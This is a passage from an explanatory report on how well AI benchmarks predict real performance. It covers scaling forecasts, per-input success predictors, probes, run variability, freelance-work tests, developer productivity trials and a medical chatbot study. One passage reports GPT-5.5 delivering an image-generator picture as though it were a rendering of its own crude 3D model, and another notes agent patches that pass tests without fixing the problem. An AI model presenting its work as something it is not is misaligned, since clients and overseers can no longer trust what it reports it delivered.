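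Models without post-training scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but far below them in mathematics and instruction following. Post-training therefore probably accounts for much of the change in mathematics scores, though the data can't separate reinforcement learning from other post-training. A forecast made in 2024 from pretraining compute could have greatly underestimated mathematics scores two years later.

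The stability on the other four benchmarks is also a more modest result than a successful forecast. The curve describes what the best recipes achieve, so a developer can use it to judge whether a target is realistic for a given budget, but not to predict a particular model's score. Zhang and colleagues also tested the curves only within the earlier models' range of compute.

Loss on ordinary text does not rank models well once they differ in their post-training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks. The rank correlation between loss on web text and benchmark score was only 0.36. They then had each model read expert solutions and measured, for example, how often it correctly predicted the next token. A combination of such measures reached a rank correlation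 of 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose it. This method requires expert solutions and some models with known scores, and it predicts how models rank rather than what they score.

Forecasts can still work for post-trained models if the developer trains every model in a family the same way. Among other families, van Adrichem and colleagues tested post-trained Qwen and Gemma models, predicting the largest models' scores from those of smaller models in the same family. But if a developer gave the largest model far more reinforcement learning than the small ones, the forecast would also have to predict the effect of the extra training, and none of these laws has a term for that.

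## Predicting success or failure from a given input

A model that fails predictably can be much more useful than an unpredictable one with the same average score. Suppose two models each read 1,000 invoices and get 900 right. Model R makes its 100 mistakes at random, while model S fails on exactly the 100 invoices that are handwritten. A company using S can send the handwritten invoices to a clerk and trust the model on the rest. If it used R instead, it would have to choose 100 invoices for the clerk at random, and about 90 of the remaining 900 would still be wrong.

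A model with a lower average score can be the safer choice. *PredictaBoard* gives the example of two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other does better on average but fails at random. The first is safer because its driver knows when to take over.

### Differences between runs and between inputs

A model's results vary for two reasons. Its chance of success differs from one input to another, and on a single input it may succeed in one run and fail in the next. For right-or-wrong results, the two kinds of variation add up:

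p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance of success on input i, and p̄ is the average of those chances. When p̄ is 90%, the left side is 0.09. If R solves each input 90% of the time, all of its 0.09 is variation between runs. S always solves the same 90% of inputs and always fails the rest, so all of its 0.09 is variation between inputs. A third model, T, always solves half the inputs and solves each of the others 80% of the time. It also scores 90%, with 0.08 of variation between runs and 0.01 between inputs.

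Pass^k is the share of inputs on which all k runs succeed. With eight runs, it is 43% for R (0.9^8), 58% for T and 90% for S. It can rank models differently from pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts. Pass@8 is almost 100% for R and 90% for S. A programmer who can check eight attempts and keep a good one should therefore prefer R. An airline whose agent gets the same request from eight customers needs all eight runs to succeed, so it should prefer S.

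Real models' results vary a good deal both between tasks and between runs of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of agents that had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. Two open models had each tried 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. One succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 40.6% of the tasks, and the other did so for 34.8%. These percentages depend on the number of attempts, because a task with a 90% chance of success produces both outcomes in 65% of sets of ten runs but only 27% of sets of three. In another collection, with 17 models and about three attempts per task, about 70% of the variation was between combinations of model and task, and about 30% was between runs of the same combination.

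Greater capability has not made models much more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 from tau-bench, the test of customer-service agents. The consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², so it is 1 if all runs have the same outcome, 0.64 at a success rate of 90%, and 0 at 50%. Average consistency scores were modest, and the newest models did not reliably score higher on both benchmarks. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely.

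Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Another possible reason is that the consistency score also rewards consistent failure. A model that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect 1 for it, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

### Why identical prompts can get different answers

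The same prompt sometimes produces different answers even at a temperature of zero, where there is no sampling. Rabanser and colleagues, citing 2025 work from Thinking Machines Lab, attribute this to rounding and to the way servers schedule calculations.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, each sum rounds to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change how it splits up such sums. The same prompt can therefore lead to different totals when the server's other traffic changes.

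The resulting differences are tiny, and the software usually still picks the same token. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one it picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two answers may diverge completely. An agent has more opportunities to diverge, because it makes many choices and each one affects what it sees next.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't let users set it, so those models' results also include variation from ordinary sampling. Repeatable arithmetic would make the answer to a fixed prompt repeatable, but the answer could still be wrong, and it could still change when another user worded the same request differently.

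### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy depends on the wording of a task, such as whether a customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every task, then divided each model's accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. They also made one in five tool calls fail in some runs, and changed details such as date formats and field names in others.

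Most models handled the failed tool calls and changed formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied a lot. The newest models generally did somewhat better than older ones. Surprisingly, an agent can recover from a broken tool and still fail when a word is replaced with a synonym, though the tests covered only a limited range of faults.

The ratio probably understates how much wording matters for single inputs. Suppose a model solves 20 of the 26 tau-bench tasks in their original wording. If it fails four of those and solves four others after the tasks are reworded, its accuracy is unchanged and the ratio is 1, even though eight results have changed. Some of those results would have changed without rewording, because results vary between runs. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester has to run each version several times and compare success rates on each task.

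A model can be sensitive to wording and still be predictable. If it reliably fails on requests with double negatives, for example, users can learn to avoid them, but they can't learn to avoid failures that depend on the choice of synonym in no recognisable pattern.

### How an assessor works

An assessor replaces the blind choice of invoices with an informed one. To build it, researchers run the model on several thousand items and record which ones it solves. They describe each item by features, which are numbers computed from its text. Features can be simple word counts, or an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A classifier then learns how the features relate to success. Logistic regression, for example, computes

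P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)))

where the x's are the features. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the recorded results. If the model often fails on long inputs, the weight on length will usually come out negative. For a new item, the assessor computes the features and returns a probability of success before the model answers.

A good assessor is calibrated, meaning the model solves about 80% of the items the assessor gives an 80% chance. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group items by predicted probability and average the gap between the prediction and the actual success rate. But a low error is not enough. An assessor that gives every invoice a 90% chance is perfectly calibrated for both R and S, but it only repeats their average score and can't identify which invoices either model will get wrong.

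The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well an assessor ranks items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose an assessor gives four items probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model solves only the first and third. The success has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

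Randomness between runs limits how well any assessor can predict success from the input alone. For model R, the best possible AUROC is 0.5, because no input is riskier than another. For model T, even an assessor given the exact chance of success on every input would reach only 0.78.

A simplified calculation shows what an AUROC is worth in practice. Take a model that is right 75% of the time, and a user who accepts only inputs with high predicted chances, so that at most 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the assessor's scores for successes and for failures follow two normal curves of equal width, the user can accept this share of inputs:

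| AUROC | Share of inputs accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | none |
| 0.70 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 41% |
| 0.84 | 65% |
| 1.00 | 83% |

If the limit is stricter and at most 1% of the accepted answers may be wrong, a user relying on an assessor with an AUROC of 0.84 can accept the model's answers to only about 6% of inputs.

### Results on one benchmark and on many

*PredictaBoard* tested 12 simple assessors on each of 41 models, for 492 pairs. The assessors trained on part of MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, and received only the text of each question as input. On the remaining questions, most did about as well as guessing, and a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best model answered about 75% of the questions correctly. The best pairs could still accept a good share of questions at an error limit of 20%, but that share fell drastically at 10% and was close to zero at limits stricter than 5%. Results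 were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks the assessors had not trained on, and different pairs did best there.

All 12 assessors relied on general-purpose text features, so these results show the limits of simple assessors more than the limits of prediction. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026) used features that describe what an item demands of whoever solves it. Most of its 18 rating guides cover abilities such as logical reasoning or areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. Each guide describes levels from 0 to 5 and above. A story in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

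GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers then ran 15 models on the items. For each model, they trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, to predict success from the 18 ratings and one further number for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with an assessor based on word embeddings and with a small language model trained to predict success directly from the question. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

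| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

When the researchers withheld whole benchmarks from training, the demand-based assessor's score fell to 0.75, and the other two assessors' scores fell by more. Its advantage is small on familiar tasks and larger on unfamiliar ones. It is also much faster to train, taking 4 seconds on a laptop processor for each model compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model, although GPT-4o has to rate the items first.

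The 0.84 is hard to compare with *PredictaBoard*'s results because it was computed on items pooled from 20 very different benchmarks. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on one about dates. If all 20 benchmarks were the same size, a predictor that used only each item's benchmark would reach an AUROC of about 0.81 for GPT-4o. The demand-based assessor reached 0.88. Much of its success may therefore come from separating easy benchmarks from hard ones, which is less useful to someone whose inputs are all similar than to someone with many kinds of work.

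The figures may also not hold for today's leading models. The newest of the 15 models were o1 and small models distilled from DeepSeek R1. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a shortage of very hard items, which would affect stronger models even more.

### Predicting a task and predicting a run

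Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that differences between tasks had a similar effect on predictions for agents. One agent solved a task from the web framework Django in nine of ten runs and another task in one of ten. A predictor that assigns each run its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because all ten runs get the same prediction. On a set of 80,036 coding runs, the same kind of predictor scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks.

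This predictor needs earlier runs of the same task, which a user with a new task doesn't have. But some of a new task's difficulty can be predicted in advance. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, Ge and colleagues predicted success on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks with an AUROC of 0.84, or 0.79 from the problem statement alone. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also built a simpler predictor that used a problem's wording and its project's name, but its AUROC was only about 0.6 on two other collections.

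The best possible AUROC for predicting failure from the input is probably well above 0.6. On tau2-bench, another customer-service test, each agent had tried each task four times. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by its task's failure rate in the other three runs, the median AUROC was 0.86. When they included the run itself, the median was 0.95. The first figure is probably too low, because three runs give only a rough estimate of difficulty, and the second is too high, because it uses the result it is meant to predict.

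Watching an agent's first steps adds little to predictions of whether it will succeed. Early in a run, monitors usually distinguished successful from failed runs of the same task with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance, though the signal became stronger later in some collections of runs. In a simulation with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only when the monitor's AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to attempt worked better. A company can therefore use an assessor that identifies hard tasks to decide which ones to give to an agent or to a stronger model, but not to decide which run of a particular task to abandon.

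### Reading the model's internal activity

An assessor can also use the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token as the model reads a prompt. Researchers can record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer will be right.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics and coding problems. For a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, while a classifier based on the problem's words had 0.64. The probe's advantage was smaller for code. For a small coding model that solved 14% of the problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and the word-based classifier had 0.86, so most of the difficulty could be predicted from the text.

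How well a question's text predicts success also varies by subject. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that a classifier reading only the question reached 0.74 on BIG-Bench Hard but 0.53 on MedQA's medical questions, barely better than guessing. Success on MedQA depends on whether the model knows a particular fact, which the wording doesn't reveal. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's first program would pass its tests. A probe's AUROC is therefore impressive only to the extent that it exceeds the AUROC from such simple features.

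More reasoning seems to make success harder to predict. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort. These figures are averages over three benchmarks, and the high-effort averages are unreliable because one benchmark has only 30 problems, of which the model got just two wrong. On 2,975 competition problems, which provide better evidence, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate over five attempts fell from 0.58 to 0.40. A drop is plausible because activations at the end of the prompt can't contain what the model will work out later.

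One possible remedy is to read the activations slightly later. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe read the activations after 48 tokens of reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-based classifier given the same text. But a language model trained to read that text predicted success across questions about as well as the probe.

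Another method measures how improbable the prompt is under the model. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used surprisal (the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability) and related measures to predict when small open models would misread idioms and other figurative language. Simpler measures, such as average token probability, often failed to detect any errors by the larger of these models, while the new measures detected some in every dataset. Some of the new measures require someone to mark the idiom first, which would be impractical for most users.

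Probes can save money even when their predictions are far from perfect. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each problem to one of five model settings, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, this matched the best setting's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. Outsiders can't use the method on closed models because the developers don't give access to activations.

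### Asking the model how confident it is

Asking a model for its own confidence requires no special access. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how likely it was to have succeeded. Newer models were better calibrated, especially the Claude models. Their ability to separate successes from failures improved on tau-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. A model can become better calibrated by lowering its confidence on every task to match its average success rate, but that wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check.

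Faulty items also distort such results. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Calibration looked clearly worse on the full set. If the answer key is wrong, a model that is confident and right is scored as overconfident.

These agents gave their confidence after finishing, so it can help a user decide whether to accept an answer but not whether to give the agent the task. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) also asked models beforehand to rate their own skill from a description of the task. The tasks were to predict one column of a table from the others, for example a person's income from survey answers, and the models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. These ratings were comparatively unreliable. The models' behavior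 on a batch of examples without known answers was a better guide to how well they would do.

The models' probabilities for single predictions were often much too high or too low across a whole task. Even so, predictions closer to 0 or 1 were more often right on many tasks, mainly those the model was good at. A user who doesn't know whether a model is good at a task therefore can't assume that its confidence in a single case is informative.

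### What people can predict

Most users have no assessor and rely on their own judgement. *PredictaBoard* describes several 2024 tests of that judgement. In an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini, people did only slightly better than guessing at predicting which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly. A study in *Nature*, also led by Lexin Zhou, found that success on hard items did not guarantee success on easy ones in the same subject. People therefore can't assume that a model has mastered the basics, as they might with a student who passed the advanced exam.

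Vafa and colleagues found that people who had seen a model answer some questions overestimated how well it would answer others, especially with larger models and when mistakes would have serious consequences. Ren and colleagues' results help explain why such generalising is risky. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and 81% was between tasks on the same data. A model that predicts income well from a survey may predict another answer in the same survey badly. However, some columns in a dataset are harder to predict than others. When the researchers measured performance relative to a conventional model trained on the data, the share between datasets rose to 53%, so models are stronger in some subjects than others.

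All the models in those tests are now old, but newer work also finds that human difficulty is an imperfect guide. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose, the correlation between those ratings and the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every effort level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did. Even at a correlation of 0.45, problems that are hard for students still tend to be harder for the model.

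Experts can do better when they judge whether a particular question is answerable. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and asked experts to rate how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. Models were more accurate on questions that experts rated easier and more feasible. The models' own confidence did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The experts' ratings probably worked partly because some experiments are hard for anyone to predict. They would help less with errors peculiar to language models, such as failing a task because a word was replaced with a synonym.

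## From test results to behaviour in real use

The last premise in the argument that a higher score means a better model is that the capability shows in real use. Whether it does depends on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds for tasks and conditions outside the test. Even if a benchmark has a correct answer key and measures the capability it is named for, a model that does well on it may disappoint a user who has different tasks or tools, or who words requests differently.

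### What a sample of items can show

The easiest inference is from a benchmark's items to other items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka state it in terms of errors. The model's average error on n items is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures the mismatch between them, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error is

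R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

which is the average over the whole population that the items come from. The first number is a good estimate of the second if the items are independent of the model, if they are independent random draws from that population, and if there are enough of them. Leaked solutions violate the first condition and very small tests violate the last.

The condition about random draws determines which tasks the score applies to. Suppose a benchmark asks questions about documents, 80% of them short, while 80% of a law firm's documents are long:

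| | Short documents | Long documents | Benchmark score | Score on the firm's documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 59% |
| Model B | 85% | 75% | 83% | 77% |

The benchmark correctly ranks A first for the mix of documents used in the test, but the firm should still buy B. If A were better on both kinds of document, it would rank first with any mix.

The review by Bean and colleagues showed that few benchmarks come close to meeting the sampling condition. For a narrow job such as filling in tax forms, someone could at least collect a sample of real forms and check whether the benchmark resembles them.

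We can't check whether a benchmark represents "general" ability, because nobody has an agreed list of the tasks that count or how much weight each should have. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticise the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general AI. A benchmark with more subjects covers more tasks, but it still can't be a random sample because nobody has defined the population of tasks to sample from.

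### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote both studies on practice at a test's type of task, accepts much of this criticism. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He also offers an explanation for why they have still been useful. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the order of the models often carries over from one dataset to another, although accuracy figures don't, even when the datasets are similar.

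The argument began with image classification. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set. Models scored lower on the new version but kept almost exactly the same order, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* recounts. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but differed from it as much as possible in everything else. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same.

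However, *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt) found that higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results on several of six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as classifying pictures from wildlife cameras or satellites. The models tested had ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. ImageNot differs from ImageNet, but both consist of images from the web, so the ranking of models on ImageNot is weaker evidence about satellite pictures than it first seems.

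For language models, the defence also requires that the models have had the same practice. The models in the ImageNet comparisons had all trained on the same images, so a better score mostly reflected a better design. Language models train on different text and have practised different kinds of test. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, rankings agreed much better once every model had received the same practice, and the table of scores was then close to rank one. In a rank-one table, each score is one number for the model multiplied by one number for the benchmark, so the models rank in the same order on every benchmark. If models P and Q have the numbers 0.9 and 0.6, and two benchmarks have 1.0 and 0.5, P scores 90% and 45% while Q scores 60% and 30%.

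A customer buys the model without that extra practice, so the rankings that matter to the customer are the less reliable ones. They still have some value, as the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* suggests. It gives scores for four models (Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) on the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance jobs, and on nine other tests. Fable 5.2 leads on all ten if AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, is judged by its graded score rather than its Elo rating. The other three models form three pairs, which makes 27 comparisons across the nine tests. Of these, 20 put the pair in the same order as the Remote Labor Index, compared with about 13 or 14 if the order were random. Three of the seven disagreements concern Astra and Opus 5.5, which are practically tied on the index. Fable 5.2's scores on the ten tests run from 41% to 89%, so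 a reader of the other nine could have guessed which model would lead on freelance work but not how much of it Fable 5.2 would complete. The evidence is limited because it covers only four models and Anthropic chose the tests.

### Research mathematics and freelance work

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance jobs. A person who could solve those problems would probably not fail four out of five of the jobs for lack of intelligence, so the two tests evidently require different things.

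*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered, which might be a 3D model of a ring, an animated advertisement or a floor plan. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project (median 11.5), and the median project cost $200. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

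A FrontierMath problem fits in a prompt and has a definite answer that a computer can check, while a freelance project fails if any important part fails. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the defects in roughly 400 evaluations of agents from 2025 and found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data visualisation. Many failures occurred because agents could not see or hear the faults in their own work, a weakness that hardly matters in a mathematics proof.

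In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects (6 of 240). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months later. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 passed 99 projects (41.3%), while Astra passed 50 and Opus 5.5 passed 51. If the results are independent, the standard error of Fable 5.2's lead over Astra is about 4 points, so the 20-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The earlier agents' low scores therefore did not reflect a fixed limit of language models.

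The improvement came partly from the harness. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first evaluations gave the models one hour per project and little of the relevant software. For the evaluation of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and provided a desktop with over 30 professional programs and, where needed, a graphics processor. It also added a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Nobody reran the 2025 models under these conditions, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from better models. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, not much less than the median freelancer's price.

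Job length does not explain models' failures on the Remote Labor Index either, since their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with human working time. In coding, by contrast, models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Models still could not do some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

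Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent. It set the agent's threshold to match human verdicts on older models, then applied the agent to new ones. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models well. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that was supposed to be a rendering of it but came from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice that the two don't match.

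Mazeika and colleagues report that human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their verdicts are reliable, because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94% of the time. Agreement will be more informative now that models pass 41% of the projects, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the work became more complex.

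Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results. It also leaves out work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. Brand and Burnham add that each project comes with exactly the information it requires, which is realistic for freelancing but not for most office jobs. They expect progress on such tests to track how useful models are as assistants for separate tasks, rather than as replacements for whole jobs.

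### Experienced programmers with and without AI

Benchmarks of this kind compare an AI's work with a person's. But many people work with a model, and researchers have to run a trial to find out whether it helps them. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they were free to use no AI at all. The measured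 effect was

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The programmers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

Earlier experiments had found that AI sped programmers up. In one, programmers with AI finished 56% faster, but they only had to write a very basic web server that passed tests they could see. That task is close to a benchmark item, and the training data probably included many such servers. The METR programmers worked on projects that averaged over a million lines of code, with strict standards and many unwritten rules that were familiar to them but unavailable to the model. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, and Becker and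 colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other programmers or later models.

METR started a second study in August 2025, when many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 programmers who returned (interval from −38% to +9%) and 4% less for 47 new ones (from −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real saving is larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A participant's post on LessWrong, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes leaving out large, open-ended tasks on which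 AI might have helped more.

This is the same sampling problem that arises with benchmarks. The coin flips make the comparison fair for the tasks that programmers submitted, but those tasks no longer represent their work. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the submitted tasks and 50% on the rest, which would take a fifth of all working time without AI. The total saving is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%.

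*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks for which the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. This supports METR's suspicion, since programmers were most likely to hold back those tasks.

More recent evidence points towards larger gains but comes from a weaker study design. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex from April 2025 to June 2026, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced work that the models estimated would take more than 24 hours. The study relies on model estimates and has no comparison group, and people who build a coding agent at OpenAI are not typical users. Even so, the 19% slowdown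 is out of date as a description of current tools, though it remains good evidence that programmers can be wrong about whether a tool is saving them time.

### Patches that pass the tests

A programmer who uses an agent's code also has to get it accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of the projects' maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it.) According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

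Maintainers are inconsistent too, and METR corrected for that by having them also review human-written patches. If they accepted, say, 70% of the human patches and 35% of the AI's, the AI's adjusted rate would be 35/70, or 50%. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, puts the average gap between test scores and merge rates at 24 percentage points. Some rejected patches had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

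METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the models could do, because the agents had no chance to read a reviewer's comments and try again, as a human programmer would. One round of comments might have made many of the rejected patches acceptable, though it would have taken some of the maintainer's time. The study does show that a score of 60% on such a benchmark doesn't mean a maintainer can hand over 60% of the project's bugs and merge the results.

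Newer tests such as FrontierCode are designed to assess whether code is fit to merge. This makes them more like real programming work, though they still leave out the conversation with the reviewer.

### Patients with a chatbot

In medicine, people's conversations with the model mattered more than the model's knowledge. Andrew Bean, who led the review of benchmark papers, also led a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

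The models alone, given the full descriptions, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed, and they did not always adopt its correct suggestions. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

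A medical exam question contains all the relevant facts because its writer knows which ones are relevant, but a patient doesn't know this. The exam therefore tests how well a model uses the relevant facts, while these conversations went wrong earlier, when the patient had to supply them.

All three models are now old, and a current model may be much better at asking for details the patient has left out. Higher scores on medical tests don't establish whether it is. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, up from 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but another language model grades the replies on that test, and no patient has to act on them. Repeating Bean's study with a current model would be a better check.

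### What a failure leaves open

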